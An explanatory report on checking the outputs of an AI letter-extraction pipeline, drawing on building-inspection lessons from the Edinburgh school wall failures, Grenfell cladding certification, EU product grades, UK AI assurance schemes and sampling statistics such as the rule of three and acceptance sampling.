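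Three walls elsewhere in Scotland had collapsed for the same reasons in January 2012, but those collapses did not prompt anyone to check schools across the country.

Independent inspection may have prevented Edinburgh's problems. The Institution of Civil Engineers told the committee that it knew of councils that had avoided them largely through closer supervision. Those councils employed clerks of works on all sites, usually present every day. Edinburgh used its own professional staff on later partnership schools and did not find the same faults there. This evidence is only suggestive, since a council that pays for daily inspection may also choose better builders and simpler designs. Whyte, whose own department had moved to full inspection teams, warned that a clerk of works "is not a panacea".

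### What Scotland has changed

Cole's inquiry recommended that public bodies become "intelligent customers" and that there be independent checks on any work builders would otherwise certify themselves. It did not blame private finance as such, but it called savings on quality assurance a false economy. Cole told the committee that the parts nobody can see afterwards are "most likely to be skimped on". The committee wanted a clerk of works on every public project unless there was a clear reason to use another method. It also wanted public bodies to have a duty to share information about dangerous faults. A minister had already told Parliament that the government had no plans to require clerks of works by law and would publish guidance instead.

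After the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017, Scottish ministers asked Cole to chair a further review. Cole wrote in *Building standards compliance and enforcement review* that the same defective masonry had by then been found in many other buildings across Scotland, including some that were not schools. His panel concluded that the Scottish system was not broken, but that officials' enforcement against bad work did not appear to be effective.

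Since 2013, verifiers have drawn up a plan for each building warrant (the permit to build), according to the Scottish Government's *High risk buildings*. The plan lists the inspections and evidence they will want before they accept the finished work. It came too late for the Edinburgh schools. A fuller compliance plan is now replacing it for high-risk buildings. These include schools, hospitals and taller blocks of flats, as CIAT (2026), the professional body for architectural technologists, explains.

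The owner or developer is supposed to contact the verifier at least 12 weeks before the first warrant application, so they can identify the riskiest parts and agree how to prove them sound. The verifier issues the plan with the warrant and updates it during construction. The Scottish Government tells builders to notify the verifier at every stage the plan lists, and warns of delays or extra inspections if they don't. At the end, the verifier has 14 days to accept or reject the completion certificate.

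The plan has space to record both the checks the verifier intended and those carried out, and it goes on a public register. With such a plan in Edinburgh, anyone comparing the two lists could have seen that no one had inspected the ties. The plan is less certain to stop a builder from covering uninspected ties. The law firm Burness Paull expects plans to define hold points, but a duty to notify, backed by the threat of delay, is closer to a witness point.

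The approach is also still voluntary. It has applied to new high-risk buildings since 1 April 2026 and will extend to other major works on such buildings in January 2027. The Scottish Government's guidance for builders and designers, *Verification during construction of high risk buildings* (2026), came out on 28 May, eight weeks after the approach took effect. The government expects to make the approach compulsory during the 2026–2031 parliament, more than a decade after Oxgangs showed the need for it.

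The same legislation would create a compliance plan manager to run the process. The owner, not the builder, would appoint this manager, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Building Regulations*, a consultation that closed in April 2026. But an owner who is losing rent may want the building open as much as the builder does, and the government has asked how to ensure the manager can act independently.

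### A gate before the main record

In the letter pipeline, the work is covered up when a program overwrites the old address in a case file with a new one. Other programs then use the new address, and nobody ordinarily has a reason to look at the letter again. A hold point would therefore go just before the overwrite. The models would put their results in a separate holding table, and a program would merge them into the main record only after a named person had checked and released them.

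Software can enforce this better than a building site can. Several of Edinburgh's schools could open without certificates because a missing certificate does not physically stop anyone from using a building. A database administrator can set permissions so that the payment program cannot read the holding table. Without that restriction, someone facing a deadline will eventually let the program read the table.

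The person who releases the results should not belong to the team that built the model or the company that sold it. DWP's developers tested their letter scanner on documents they had also used to tune it, which is like a bricklayer signing off their own wall. A better choice is someone from the office that has to work with the records and answer the phone when they are wrong. That person needs a written standard and the authority to refuse. A supplier who earns a fee for every letter processed, with no deduction for wrong values, also has an incentive to put volume ahead of accuracy.

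The harder question is how much work one release should cover. There are three obvious choices:

| | Each new version | Each day's batch | Each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What waits | A new model, instruction, threshold or file converter | One day's extracted values | One letter's values |
| What the person examines | Results on letters with known answers | Totals, failures, odd patterns and a sample | The letter itself |
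| Main cost | Slower changes | Up to a day's delay | About 208 hours of reading a day |
| What can slip through | Faults that appear only on unfamiliar letters | Scattered errors | The reader's own mistakes |

The figure of 208 hours assumes 30 seconds for each of 25,000 letters. That is full-time work for about 28 people, and it would make the pipeline largely manual again. A later section considers whether people should read a selected few letters.

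Construction does not hold each item for inspection either. At the usual British density of 2.5 ties per square metre, 100 square metres of wall contain 250 ties, and one signature may cover them all. A daily batch of letters is comparable to a section of wall in that respect, but an approved wall does not change, while the pipeline starts on new letters the next morning. Approving a version of the component is therefore more like approving the bricklayer than the wall. The approval is evidence of how the component handled the test letters, and its value for tomorrow's letters depends on how similar they are to those.

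An office therefore needs both kinds of gate. The version gate should cover any change that can affect the results, including rewording a label. DWP's staff adjusted the scanner's thresholds after launch, and under this rule each adjustment would have needed a release. A sensible test is to run the old and new versions on the same day's post, keep the new results in the holding table and have people read the letters whose results differ.

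The batch gate is for faults that appear in bulk. The person releasing a batch at Veterans Affairs would probably have noticed 1,100 contracts worth exactly $34 million each. At ICE, a sudden rise in the share of experienced recruits might have prompted a question, although the agency may have expected a high share anyway. Neither gate does much to catch errors like the one at 74 Mill Lane. If the model misreads 1% of addresses every day, today's batch looks like yesterday's, and only comparing the addresses with the letters will reveal the errors.

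The gate belongs before actions that are hard to undo, such as paying money or overwriting a record. A new bank account, for example, can sit in the holding table until evening if the next payment run is in the morning. An urgent flag should go straight through because it only adds information. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time, while a late flag may leave someone in danger overnight.

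### Opening up a letter instead of a wall

The engineers who inspected the 16 other schools from outside were doing a kind of format check. The walls looked sound, just as 74 Mill Lane looks like an address. The committee concluded that a visual inspection had been the wrong way to decide whether pupils could return. An office that doubts its extraction model should be equally wary of scanning a column of plausible addresses, and has to check the addresses against the letters instead.

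That takes little work if the office has prepared for it. Each value in the main record needs a link to the place in the letter where the model found it, along with the model version, the date and the name of the person who released it. The office should also keep the old value and the instructions and thresholds in force at the time. Cole's inquiry had trouble obtaining the original drawings, and could not tell whether some missing wall supports had ever been in the design. Without the old instructions, an office would be equally unable to tell whether an error came from the model departing from its instructions or from the instructions themselves.

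Suppose staff discover that one version of the address model tends to confuse 1 and 7, after it has read 500,000 letters over 20 working days. Rereading them all at a minute each would take more than 8,300 hours. With the links in place, the office can pick out the letters that version handled, run a corrected version on the stored scans and compare the two sets of addresses. If they differ on 2% of letters, people have 10,000 to read, which takes about 167 hours. This method misses any address that both versions misread in the same way, so staff also need to check some of the letters on which the versions agree. Even so, the checking would take one or two people about a month, and no builder could re-examine half a million ties with that little labour.

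Reopening corrects the record but does not undo what other systems have already done with it. If the office has sent money to the wrong bank account, it may never recover that money, even though it can correct the account details in seconds.

It also depends on keeping the right version of the document. A plain-text copy is not enough, because the converter may have dropped the highlighting or the software may have passed on only the first page. Even a scan can be wrong, as happened with the Xerox machines. Once an office shreds its paper letters, it can no longer check the scans against them, so shredding should have its own hold point, with no batch shredded until someone has compared a sample of the scans with the paper.

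Sooner or later most offices must delete the scans as well. UK data protection law bars them from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and letters about illness or debt are risky to store. Deletion does more harm when errors surface slowly. If every error has the same small chance of discovery each day and lasts 250 working days on average, about 37% will still be undiscovered after 250 working days (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). An office that deletes each scan after that time loses the means to check more than a third of its errors.

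One compromise is to delete the letter but keep a small image of the line each value came from. That would settle whether the woman lives at 14 or 74 Mill Lane, but it would not help if the model had overlooked a new bank account she also reported, because the software would have saved images only for the values the model found.

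## What does a certificate prove about a hidden component?

An office that buys its extraction model cannot watch the supplier build it. Builders have the same problem with factory-made parts. They cannot tell by looking whether a steel bar is strong enough, so they rely on certificates, in which an outside body confirms that something meets a standard. How much a certificate proves depends on what that body examined.

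A certificate for a wall tie can cover four different things. The first is the manufacturer's management system, meaning its procedures for buying steel, training staff and handling complaints. The second is a specimen, which a laboratory pulls until it breaks. The third is continuing production, which an inspector checks by returning to the factory and taking ties off the line. The fourth is the tie as installed, at its actual depth in the wall.

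A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on another. A well-run company can design a weak tie, and a strong specimen may come from an unusually good batch. Even if the ties at Oxgangs had passed every factory test, the wall would still have fallen, because the gap between its layers was too wide for them.

### How the EU grades construction products

In Europe, the law sets how much of this checking an outside body must do. An annex to the new construction products regulation (European Union, 2024) defines the grades of outside checking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1310* (European Commission, 2026), published in August, assigns them to types of product.

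| Grade | Who tests the product type | Outside audit of the factory | Outside tests of production samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+ | Outside body | Yes | Yes | Reinforcing steel |
| 1 | Outside body | Yes | No | Fire alarms |
| 2+ | Manufacturer | Yes | No | Exterior cladding kits |
| 3 | Outside laboratory | No | No | Wall ties |
| 4 | Manufacturer | No | No | Sinks |

Manufacturers must control their own production in every grade. In grades 1+ and 1, an outside body chooses the specimens, among other tasks. In grade 2+, the manufacturer chooses and tests them, while the outside body reviews the documents and audits the factory. Grade 3+ applies only to environmental figures.

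The Commission's criteria include the intended use, the damage a defect could do, the likelihood of manufacturing errors and how easy they are to detect. One product can therefore have several grades. Door hardware is grade 1 on an escape route and grade 3 elsewhere. Cladding kits are generally grade 2+, but a separate rule for their reaction to fire can put that property in grade 1 or grade 3.

These criteria would put the letter pipeline's bank account field in the strictest grade because errors there are costly, and the urgency flag in the same grade because its errors are hard to detect. Grade 4 would probably be enough for the date on the letter, although the same model extracts it.

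The manufacturer also signs a declaration that lists each relevant characteristic of the product with its value. If it declares no value for a characteristic, it must write "NULL" and cannot refer the reader to another document instead. On a similar form for AI, DWP would have had to write "NULL" beside the precision and recall of its letter scanner.

All these grades describe the product only as it leaves the factory. A builder can't learn from them whether someone has since cut the product, folded it or combined it with something else, and such changes made a great difference at Grenfell Tower.

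### The panels on Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower's new cladding panels had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. These panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast, according to *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report. Arconic made the material in France and sold it as flat sheets under the name Reynobond 55 PE. A specialist firm then either prepared the sheets for riveting to a frame or, as at Grenfell, folded them into cassettes, which hang on hidden rails.

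In December 2004 the French building research centre CSTB burned both forms of the panel, riveted and cassette, for Arconic. The riveted panel achieved class B on the European scale, which runs from A to F. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat. Arconic treated this as a freak result, did not repeat the test at the time, and kept telling customers that both forms were class B. In later tests before the fire, no version of the product reached class B.

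Even the good result, a class B, was doubtful. Claude Wehrle, who handled the certification for Arconic, wrote to colleagues in 2016 that the company had got it by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not establish what he meant, but noted that the specimen had an air gap of at least 50 mm behind it, whereas later tests used a more realistic 20 mm.

Arconic wanted to sell to British housing projects, which always required a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products. On its application form, the BBA asked for all relevant data from the previous three years. Arconic listed only fire tests on a different version of the panel, with a fire-retardant core. When the BBA's project manager, Hamo Gregorian, asked for data on the standard core, Wehrle sent him the riveted result and called it "the fire reaction certificate for our product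 Reynobond PE". The Inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the cassette test. Arconic rejects this and, according to The Independent, denies having misled "any certification body, customer, or the public".

The BBA could have noticed the gap without Arconic's help. CSTB had reported that class B applied only to the riveted form, yet the BBA accepted it for the product as a whole. Gregorian, who was not a fire specialist and left such questions to colleagues, considered the method of fixing irrelevant because the BBA was assessing the panel as it left the factory. In the contract, "cladding panels" replaced "cladding system". The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called this approach "fundamentally unsound" because nobody puts a flat sheet on a building without first cutting or folding it, and the European test had to use the panel in one of those finished forms.

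The BBA issued the certificate in January 2008. Six years later Arconic sent it to Harley, the cladding contractor for Grenfell, which passed it to the main contractor, Rydon, and the architects, Studio E. None of them could have learned about the cassette test from Arconic, which didn't disclose it to any customer or certifier in Britain before the fire. Their certificate was based on a riveted specimen, but they were about to install cassettes.

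The Inquiry also criticised how the tower's insulation was tested. It found that in 2014 the manufacturer, Celotex, had tested its RS5000 boards in a wall system containing two sets of fire-resistant boards. The Independent reported that the Inquiry said this happened "with the complicity of" the testing organisation, the Building Research Establishment. RS5000 had a certificate too, from Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors.

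Neither case suggests that certificates are worthless. CSTB's cassette test worked, revealing the danger more than 12 years before the fire. Certification failed because the manufacturer could decide which results the certifier saw, and because the certificate did not tie its fire rating to the form of panel tested.

### What the UK is changing

The British government responded to the Inquiry in February 2025 with a consultation paper on construction products, then published its reform plans a year later. The government's *National regulation* describes the plans as covering testing and certification, product information and enforcement.

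The current rules don't cover most construction products. The law firm Gowling WLG's *Construction products reform white paper published key headlines* puts the regulated share at about a third, and GS1 UK's *Government publishes Construction Products Reform White Paper* cites government research that puts it at 37%. Under the proposed reforms, the remaining products would have to meet a general safety requirement unless the manufacturer opts for a technical assessment. Breaches could bring unlimited fines and up to two years in prison, according to Mills & Reeve's *Construction products regulatory reforms*. The housing ministry, MHCLG, aims to introduce the regulations at the end of 2026 and bring them into force in late 2027, according to its *Consultation on the General Safety Requirement for Construction Products* (2026).

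Arconic's panel already had a certificate, so wider coverage alone would not have exposed its cassette test. The changes to testing and certification matter more in such cases. The threat of prison might also deter a manufacturer from leaving a bad result out of an application.

### What the AI certificates cover

The supplier of a document model may well offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The standard covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records for developing or using AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has these procedures and follows them.

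UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, checks certifiers' competence under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing UKAS's first round of AI accreditation, and another 12 organisations had applications under way.

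UKAS assesses the certifier, the certifier assesses the supplier's procedures, and the procedures govern how the supplier's staff build and test a model. None of these steps requires anyone to read a letter. The certificate can still be useful, because a supplier with good records is more likely to notice a fault, know which version caused it and warn its customers. But accreditation doesn't guarantee that a certifier is careful. UKAS was also monitoring the certifying bodies that the Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined.

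System cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what weaknesses they found, are closer to the test of a specimen. Outside testers contribute to some of them, but the developer generally chooses the tests and writes the report, which is the arrangement construction uses for sinks. Much of the content covers dangerous abilities and misuse, and an owner won't find the share of handwritten addresses the model misreads.

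A benchmark score also comes from a specimen, tested on a fixed set of documents. If everyone uses the same documents and scoring, the results help a buyer decide which models to try. However, a supplier can run a benchmark with five different instructions and publish only the best score, so a buyer should ask for every result, including the bad ones. The BBA asked Arconic the same question on its form, so the contract should require a full answer and set a penalty for leaving something out.

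Third-party audits vary so much that the name alone gives little information about what was checked. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes an audit by the standards body BSI that assesses an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets. Some auditors get full access to a system's inner workings, while others see only documents. An audit at the supplier's premises is also a test of a specimen. To examine the component as installed, an auditor can compare a random sample of the owner's letters with the values in the owner's database.

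| Evidence | What someone examined | What the owner of the letter pipeline learns about its error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The supplier's management system | No figure, only that the supplier has procedures for finding and handling errors |
| System card | A specimen, mostly tested by its developer | No figure for letters, but some known weaknesses |
| Benchmark score | A specimen, on other people's documents | Which models are worth trying |
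| Audit at the supplier | A specimen, on documents the auditor or supplier chose | A rough figure, if those documents resemble the owner's |
| Audit in the pipeline | The component as installed | An estimate for the letters and period sampled |

The table does not cover continuing production. For reinforcing steel, an outside body keeps inspecting the factory and testing samples of its steel. The equivalent for the letter pipeline would be an outsider who regularly samples processed letters and checks the extracted values against them. None of the common AI certificates requires this. An ISO certifier returns for follow-up audits, but only to review the procedures again. This matters because a supplier may replace the model after certification, a problem discussed in a later section.

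### How an honest score can mislead

A supplier can report its test results in full and the buyer can still end up with the wrong error rate. Suppose a component misreads 0.5% of the fields in typed letters and 6% of those in handwritten ones. The supplier tests it on a collection in which 95% of the letters are typed:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 6% ≈ 0.8%

In the owner's post, 30% of the letters are handwritten:

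0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 6% ≈ 2.2%

The letter pipeline produces 125,000 values a day, so the owner expects about 970 errors but gets about 2,690, even though nobody has lied and the component is performing exactly as it did in the test.

The owner can easily avoid this error if the supplier publishes separate rates for typed and handwritten letters, because it can then recalculate the overall rate for its own mix of the two. This correction works only as far as the owner's handwritten letters resemble the supplier's. If the supplier collected neat forms and the owner receives pencilled notes from people in distress, 6% will also be too low. A useful certificate would therefore describe the test documents in enough detail for a buyer to judge how closely they resemble its own.

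### Is it worth certifying AI components at all?

Certification is usually justified on the grounds that buyers cannot test everything themselves, though this is less true for common fields. An office can have staff read 2,000 of its own letters at a minute each, which takes about 33 hours, and use the same correct answers to compare any number of suppliers. But only about ten of those letters would be urgent, too few to show how well a model finds such cases. The office may also be unable to send real letters about illness and debt to every bidder, and it has little means of checking how a supplier secures its systems or tests its updates. A specialist can do this work once for hundreds of buyers.

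Common measures would help even buyers who do their own tests. If one supplier counts an address with a wrong postcode as wrong and another counts it as mostly right, their "99% accuracy" figures mean different things. Builders can compare cladding panels from different manufacturers because fire classes have fixed definitions.

The main objection is that there may be no stable product to certify. The *DocOps* benchmark and the Amazon researchers' test of file converters found that a model's results depend on its instructions, the documents it receives and the software around it. A certificate for the model alone would stay the same even if the office reworded a label, moved a threshold or replaced the converter.

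A language model on its own is a semi-finished product, like a flat sheet before it is folded. The office or its contractor then builds it into a pipeline. Certifying the model separately and leaving the buyer to assume that the result holds in any pipeline would repeat the mistake the BBA made with the flat sheet.

Certification is also slow. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In that survey, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out of the scheme because of the cost. The government also warns that certifying AI assurance methods now could suggest a consensus that does not yet exist.

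Although the objection rules out certifying a model on its own, a complete component in a fixed configuration could still be certified. The certificate would list the model version, instructions, thresholds and file converter, describe the test letters, and give an error rate for each field and type of letter. Any change to the configuration would invalidate it. Even then, the certificate would mainly help narrow the choice of suppliers, and the owner would still have to measure errors on its own post before adding the results to the main record.

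Certifiers could also agree on a common method instead of a common result. Every owner would then measure its error rate the same way, so the figures would be comparable even though each owner used its own letters. The government considered something similar, a quality mark for auditors' processes, but judged the market too immature for it.

### Britain's plan for an AI assurance profession

The government has decided to start by making AI assurance a recognised profession, with a code of ethics, agreed skills and eventually some form of certification or register for the people who do the checking. Its roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products. The government has also set aside £11 million for new methods of assurance.

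According to the roadmap, more than 524 companies were active in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024. They contributed about £1 billion to the economy and employed an estimated 12,500 people. The market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed. The quality of the assurance is harder to establish than the size of the market. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited body, and the roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

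In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to build the AI assurance profession. In *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, BCS, the chartered institute that leads the consortium, lists UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the members. In its first year the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework and a list of the information auditors need. Work on these was under way in autumn 2026, according to *One year on* by techUK, the trade association that runs the consortium's industry advisory group.

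BSI also sells AI audits, so at least one consortium member has a commercial interest in the rules it is helping to write. That is hard to avoid in a young field where few others have the experience, and the independent members may balance it. A voluntary code is a weaker safeguard than a contract, and the BBA did not get the most important test result even though its contract obliged Arconic to disclose its test data.

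A register would make it easier for the owner of the letter pipeline to find a competent auditor. The list of information requirements may be more useful, because auditors told the government that companies often refuse them the access they need, citing commercial secrecy. Until that list exists, an office has to negotiate its own access to the supplier's test results, version history and settings, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

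## How many outputs must be checked?

An office that measures errors on its own post has to decide how many letters to read. Reading only a handful proves little, and reading them all takes too much work. Manufacturers and builders have long used the same few formulas to choose a number in between, and most of these formulas also work for letters.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a clerk draws 300 of the day's 25,000 letters at random, compares the extracted values with the scans and finds no faulty letter. Some of the other letters may still be faulty, because a sample can miss them by luck. If a share *p* of all letters is faulty, the chance that *n* random letters are all correct is

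(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a fault rate of 2%, a clean sample of 300 would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the clerk can rule that rate out. At 0.5%, it would occur 22% of the time, so that rate is still quite possible. The conventional cutoff is 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After reading 300 letters and finding no faults, the clerk can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the letters are faulty. This method sets the limit too low at most one time in 20. But 1% of the day's post is still 250 letters. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 clean letters, or 50 hours of reading at a minute each.

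If the clerk finds any faulty letters, the exact binomial bound replaces the rule of three. The chance of finding exactly *k* faulty letters is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters from *n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which the clerk would find *k* or fewer faulty letters only 5% of the time.

| Faulty letters among 300 | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound | Faulty letters a day at that bound |
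|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 250 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 390 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 640 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 1,400 |

The number of outputs that must be checked hardly depends on the size of the batch. A sample of 300 gives almost as much assurance about 25,000 letters as about 2,500, so a large office can check a much smaller share of its letters.

### Accepting or rejecting a day's batch

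The person who releases a batch from the holding table needs a rule fixed in advance. Acceptance sampling provides one by accepting or rejecting the whole batch on the number of defects in a random sample. Under one such plan, the clerk reads 80 letters and accepts the batch if two or fewer are faulty. The binomial formula gives the chance that a batch passes:

| Faulty letters in the batch | Chance of acceptance |
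|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 3% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 8% | 4% |

This plan rarely rejects a good batch, but it lets a batch with 1,250 faulty letters through almost a quarter of the time. A stricter limit would catch more bad batches but also reject more good ones. Only a larger sample reduces both kinds of error. If the clerk reads 200 letters and allows four faults, the batch with 1% faulty letters passes 95% of the time and the one with 5% passes only about 3%.

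Repeating the check every day also helps. A pipeline that steadily gets 5% of letters wrong would pass the smaller plan five days in a row in fewer than one week in a thousand. At 2%, it would pass all five days in about 30% of weeks, so the office should also add up its daily results. Over 20 working days the clerk reads 1,600 letters, enough to estimate a fault rate near 1% to within about half a percentage point.

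Even a pipeline that stays at 1% fails the test about one day in 21. The office therefore has to decide beforehand what to do when a batch is rejected. Factories often inspect every item in a rejected batch, but here that would take more than 400 hours. It is more practical to hold the batch, find out what the faulty letters have in common and read the other letters that share it.

### Why a random sample misses rare errors

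The letter pipeline overlooks 25 of its 125 urgent letters a day. That is 20% of the urgent letters but only 0.1% of the post. A random sample of 300 contains at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

On roughly three days out of four, the clerk sees no missed letters. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 250 misses a day, twice the number of urgent letters that arrive. Such a sample can be good evidence about addresses but is not useful for estimating recall.

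The remedy is to read more letters where misses are likely and then correct for the uneven selection. The urgency model gives every letter a score, and many of the letters it wrongly leaves unflagged probably score just below the threshold. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged letters contain 20 of the 25 misses, and the other 23,346 contain five. The clerk reads 250 from each group, which takes a little over eight hours. A typical day looks like this:

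| Unflagged letters | Letters in group | Letters read | Each stands for | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| All others | 23,346 | 250 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24,346 | 500 | | 5 | 20 |

The clerk finds about ten times as many misses as in a plain random sample of 500. Since the pipeline correctly flagged 100 urgent letters, the estimated recall is 100/120, or 83%, close to the true 80%.

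About one day in 19, however, the clerk finds a miss in the large group. That miss counts as 93, and the estimated recall drops below 50%. The estimates are right on average over many days, but the large group makes any single day's estimate unreliable. In an audit of job advertisements described below, one reading in the largest group could stand for 300 records. Skipping the clerk's large group would make the daily estimates steadier but permanently wrong, because its misses would never be counted. It is better to divide the group further using a second clue, such as a list of words that often appear in urgent letters.

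Pinterest uses this approach every day to estimate how many views go to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a model's risk score. A small constant keeps that chance above zero even for posts with very low scores. The estimate weights each selected post by one divided by its chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

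Unequal weights have a cost, which the Pinterest team tracks with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 500 letters in the example, this comes to about 271. The 500 letters are much better than a plain sample of the same size for finding missed urgent letters, but for an unrelated question, such as the share of wrong addresses, they are only about as informative as a plain sample of 271.

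Pinterest also has a language model label the selected posts. Compared with purely human review, this made labelling about 15 times faster and cut its cost by more than 90%. Rare categories make it risky, though, because a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If θ is the true share, *r* the model's recall and *f* the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, the measured share is

θ_measured = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

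Suppose a second model with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% searched all 24,346 unflagged letters. It would find about 22 of the 25 misses and add about 24 false ones, nearly doubling the count. Pinterest can reverse the formula when *f* is large enough to matter:

θ = (θ_measured − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

That requires a good estimate of *f*, so the rule of three applies again. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, people would have to read 3,000 non-urgent letters and confirm that the model had flagged none of them. A second model makes daily counting easier, but people still have to read letters.

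### When 600 fields are worth 300

So far each letter has counted as one item. A clerk who opens a letter can check all five fields, so 120 letters yield 600 checked values. But a crumpled page or faint handwriting tends to spoil several fields at once, which means that the second field on a page adds less information than a field from a new letter. The design effect is the factor by which such grouping reduces the information in a sample. For groups of equal size it is

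design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of fields per letter, and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same letter are correlated, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if a letter's fields are always all right or all wrong. With five fields and a ρ of 0.25, the design effect is 2, so the 600 fields are equivalent to 300 independent ones. If all 600 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, or 1,250 wrong values a day, rather than the 0.5% that 600 independent fields would give. A design effect of 2 is realistic. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) reports design effects of 1.84 to 2.45 on receipts and forms.

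The clerk could avoid the loss by checking one field in each of 600 letters, but that is usually a less efficient use of time. If opening a letter takes 40 seconds and checking a field takes four, checking all five fields in 120 letters takes two hours and provides 150 effective values an hour. Checking one field in each of 600 letters takes more than seven hours and provides 82 an hour. The office can check whole letters as long as it doesn't count the fields as independent.

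Trays of letters cause the same problem on a larger scale. If all 300 letters come from the morning's first tray, they mostly show how well one scanner worked for half an hour.

### How builders judge concrete from a few tests

To find out how strong a finished column is without destroying it, technicians fill small cylinders with the same concrete, let them harden and crush them. The American Concrete Institute explains that under its building code, ACI 318-19, the decisive tests normally take place after 28 days.

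The US trade association NRMCA (2021) sets out two acceptance rules for concrete strength. The average of any three consecutive tests must reach the specified strength. If the specified strength is 35 megapascals (MPa) or less, no single test may fall more than 3.5 MPa below it. Properly designed concrete still fails these rules in about one test in 100 because of normal variation.

Concrete suppliers aim above the specified strength because test results vary. Suppose the specified strength is 30 MPa and single tests have a standard deviation of 3 MPa. The average of three tests then has a standard deviation of 3/√3, or about 1.7 MPa. To keep that average above 30 MPa 99% of the time, the supplier must aim 2.33 of these smaller standard deviations higher, at about 34 MPa. About 9% of single tests will still fall below 30 MPa, which is close to the 10% of concrete that Connolly tells builders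 to expect in *Expect Compressive Strength Test Results Less Than Specified Strength on Every Project!*.

Three tests of concrete can be informative because each measures how far the concrete is from the limit. An extracted address is either right or wrong, so each check gives much less information. Three correct letters in a row would be compatible with a fault rate of up to 63%.

The building also has some strength to spare, because designers multiply the calculated strength of each part by a factor below one. ForConstructionPros notes that this factor partly allows for weak concrete. An address has no such margin, since one wrong digit sends the letter to another house.

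When a concrete strength test falls too far short, engineers can drill three cores from the structure. According to ACI's *Low-strength cylinder test results*, the concrete is adequate if the cores average at least 85% of the specified strength and none is below 75%. The office can similarly respond to a failed batch by taking a second sample from the kind of letter that had the faults. It should set the limits for that sample in advance, or a manager under pressure will be tempted to keep drawing samples until one passes.

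### Opening up Hung Hom station

Hong Kong had to use sampling on a much larger scale at an extension to Hung Hom railway station, where concrete already covered the work to be checked. The extension has two large concrete slabs, one above the other, between underground walls. Threaded steel sleeves called couplers join the reinforcing bars, and each bar has to be screwed in far enough to hold. In May 2018, about 18 months after the structure was finished, reports alleged that workers had cut the threads off some bars instead of screwing them in.

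The MTR Corporation, the rail company in charge of the project, could not produce complete construction records, so it proposed breaking open the concrete at 28 random places in each slab to expose at least 84 couplers. If all of them were sound, the company could say with 95% confidence that no more than 3.5% of the couplers in that slab were badly connected, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Government accepts holistic assessment strategy for Hung Hom Station Extension*. The rule of three gives about 3.6% (3/84), and the exact formula gives 3.5%.

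Statisticians from the University of Hong Kong, not the company or its contractor, drew the sample of places while officials and company representatives watched, as shown in a photograph published by the Transport and Logistics Bureau (2018). An office can easily do the same by having a program outside the supplier's control draw the sample of letters after the pipeline has processed them.

*Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (Hartmann and Hansford, 2020) gives 183 valid results for the couplers, 48 of which (26%) showed defects. Only five bars had been cut, and another five had never been connected. The other 38 defects were mostly bars that workers had not screwed in far enough, a problem that had hardly featured in the original allegations. A search for cut bars alone could have missed this problem, whereas a random sample reveals whatever faults are common.

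For the strength calculation, engineers used defect rates of 36.6% for the upper slab and 33.2% for the lower one, both including a 95% margin. They calculated the margin with the binomial formula, which treats couplers as independent. But the same workers probably fitted neighbouring couplers, and the assessment noted the high percentage of bad connections "discovered at the same location". If the design effect had been 2, the original 84 couplers would have given only as much information as 42 independent ones, and even finding no defects would not have ruled out a defect rate of about 7%.

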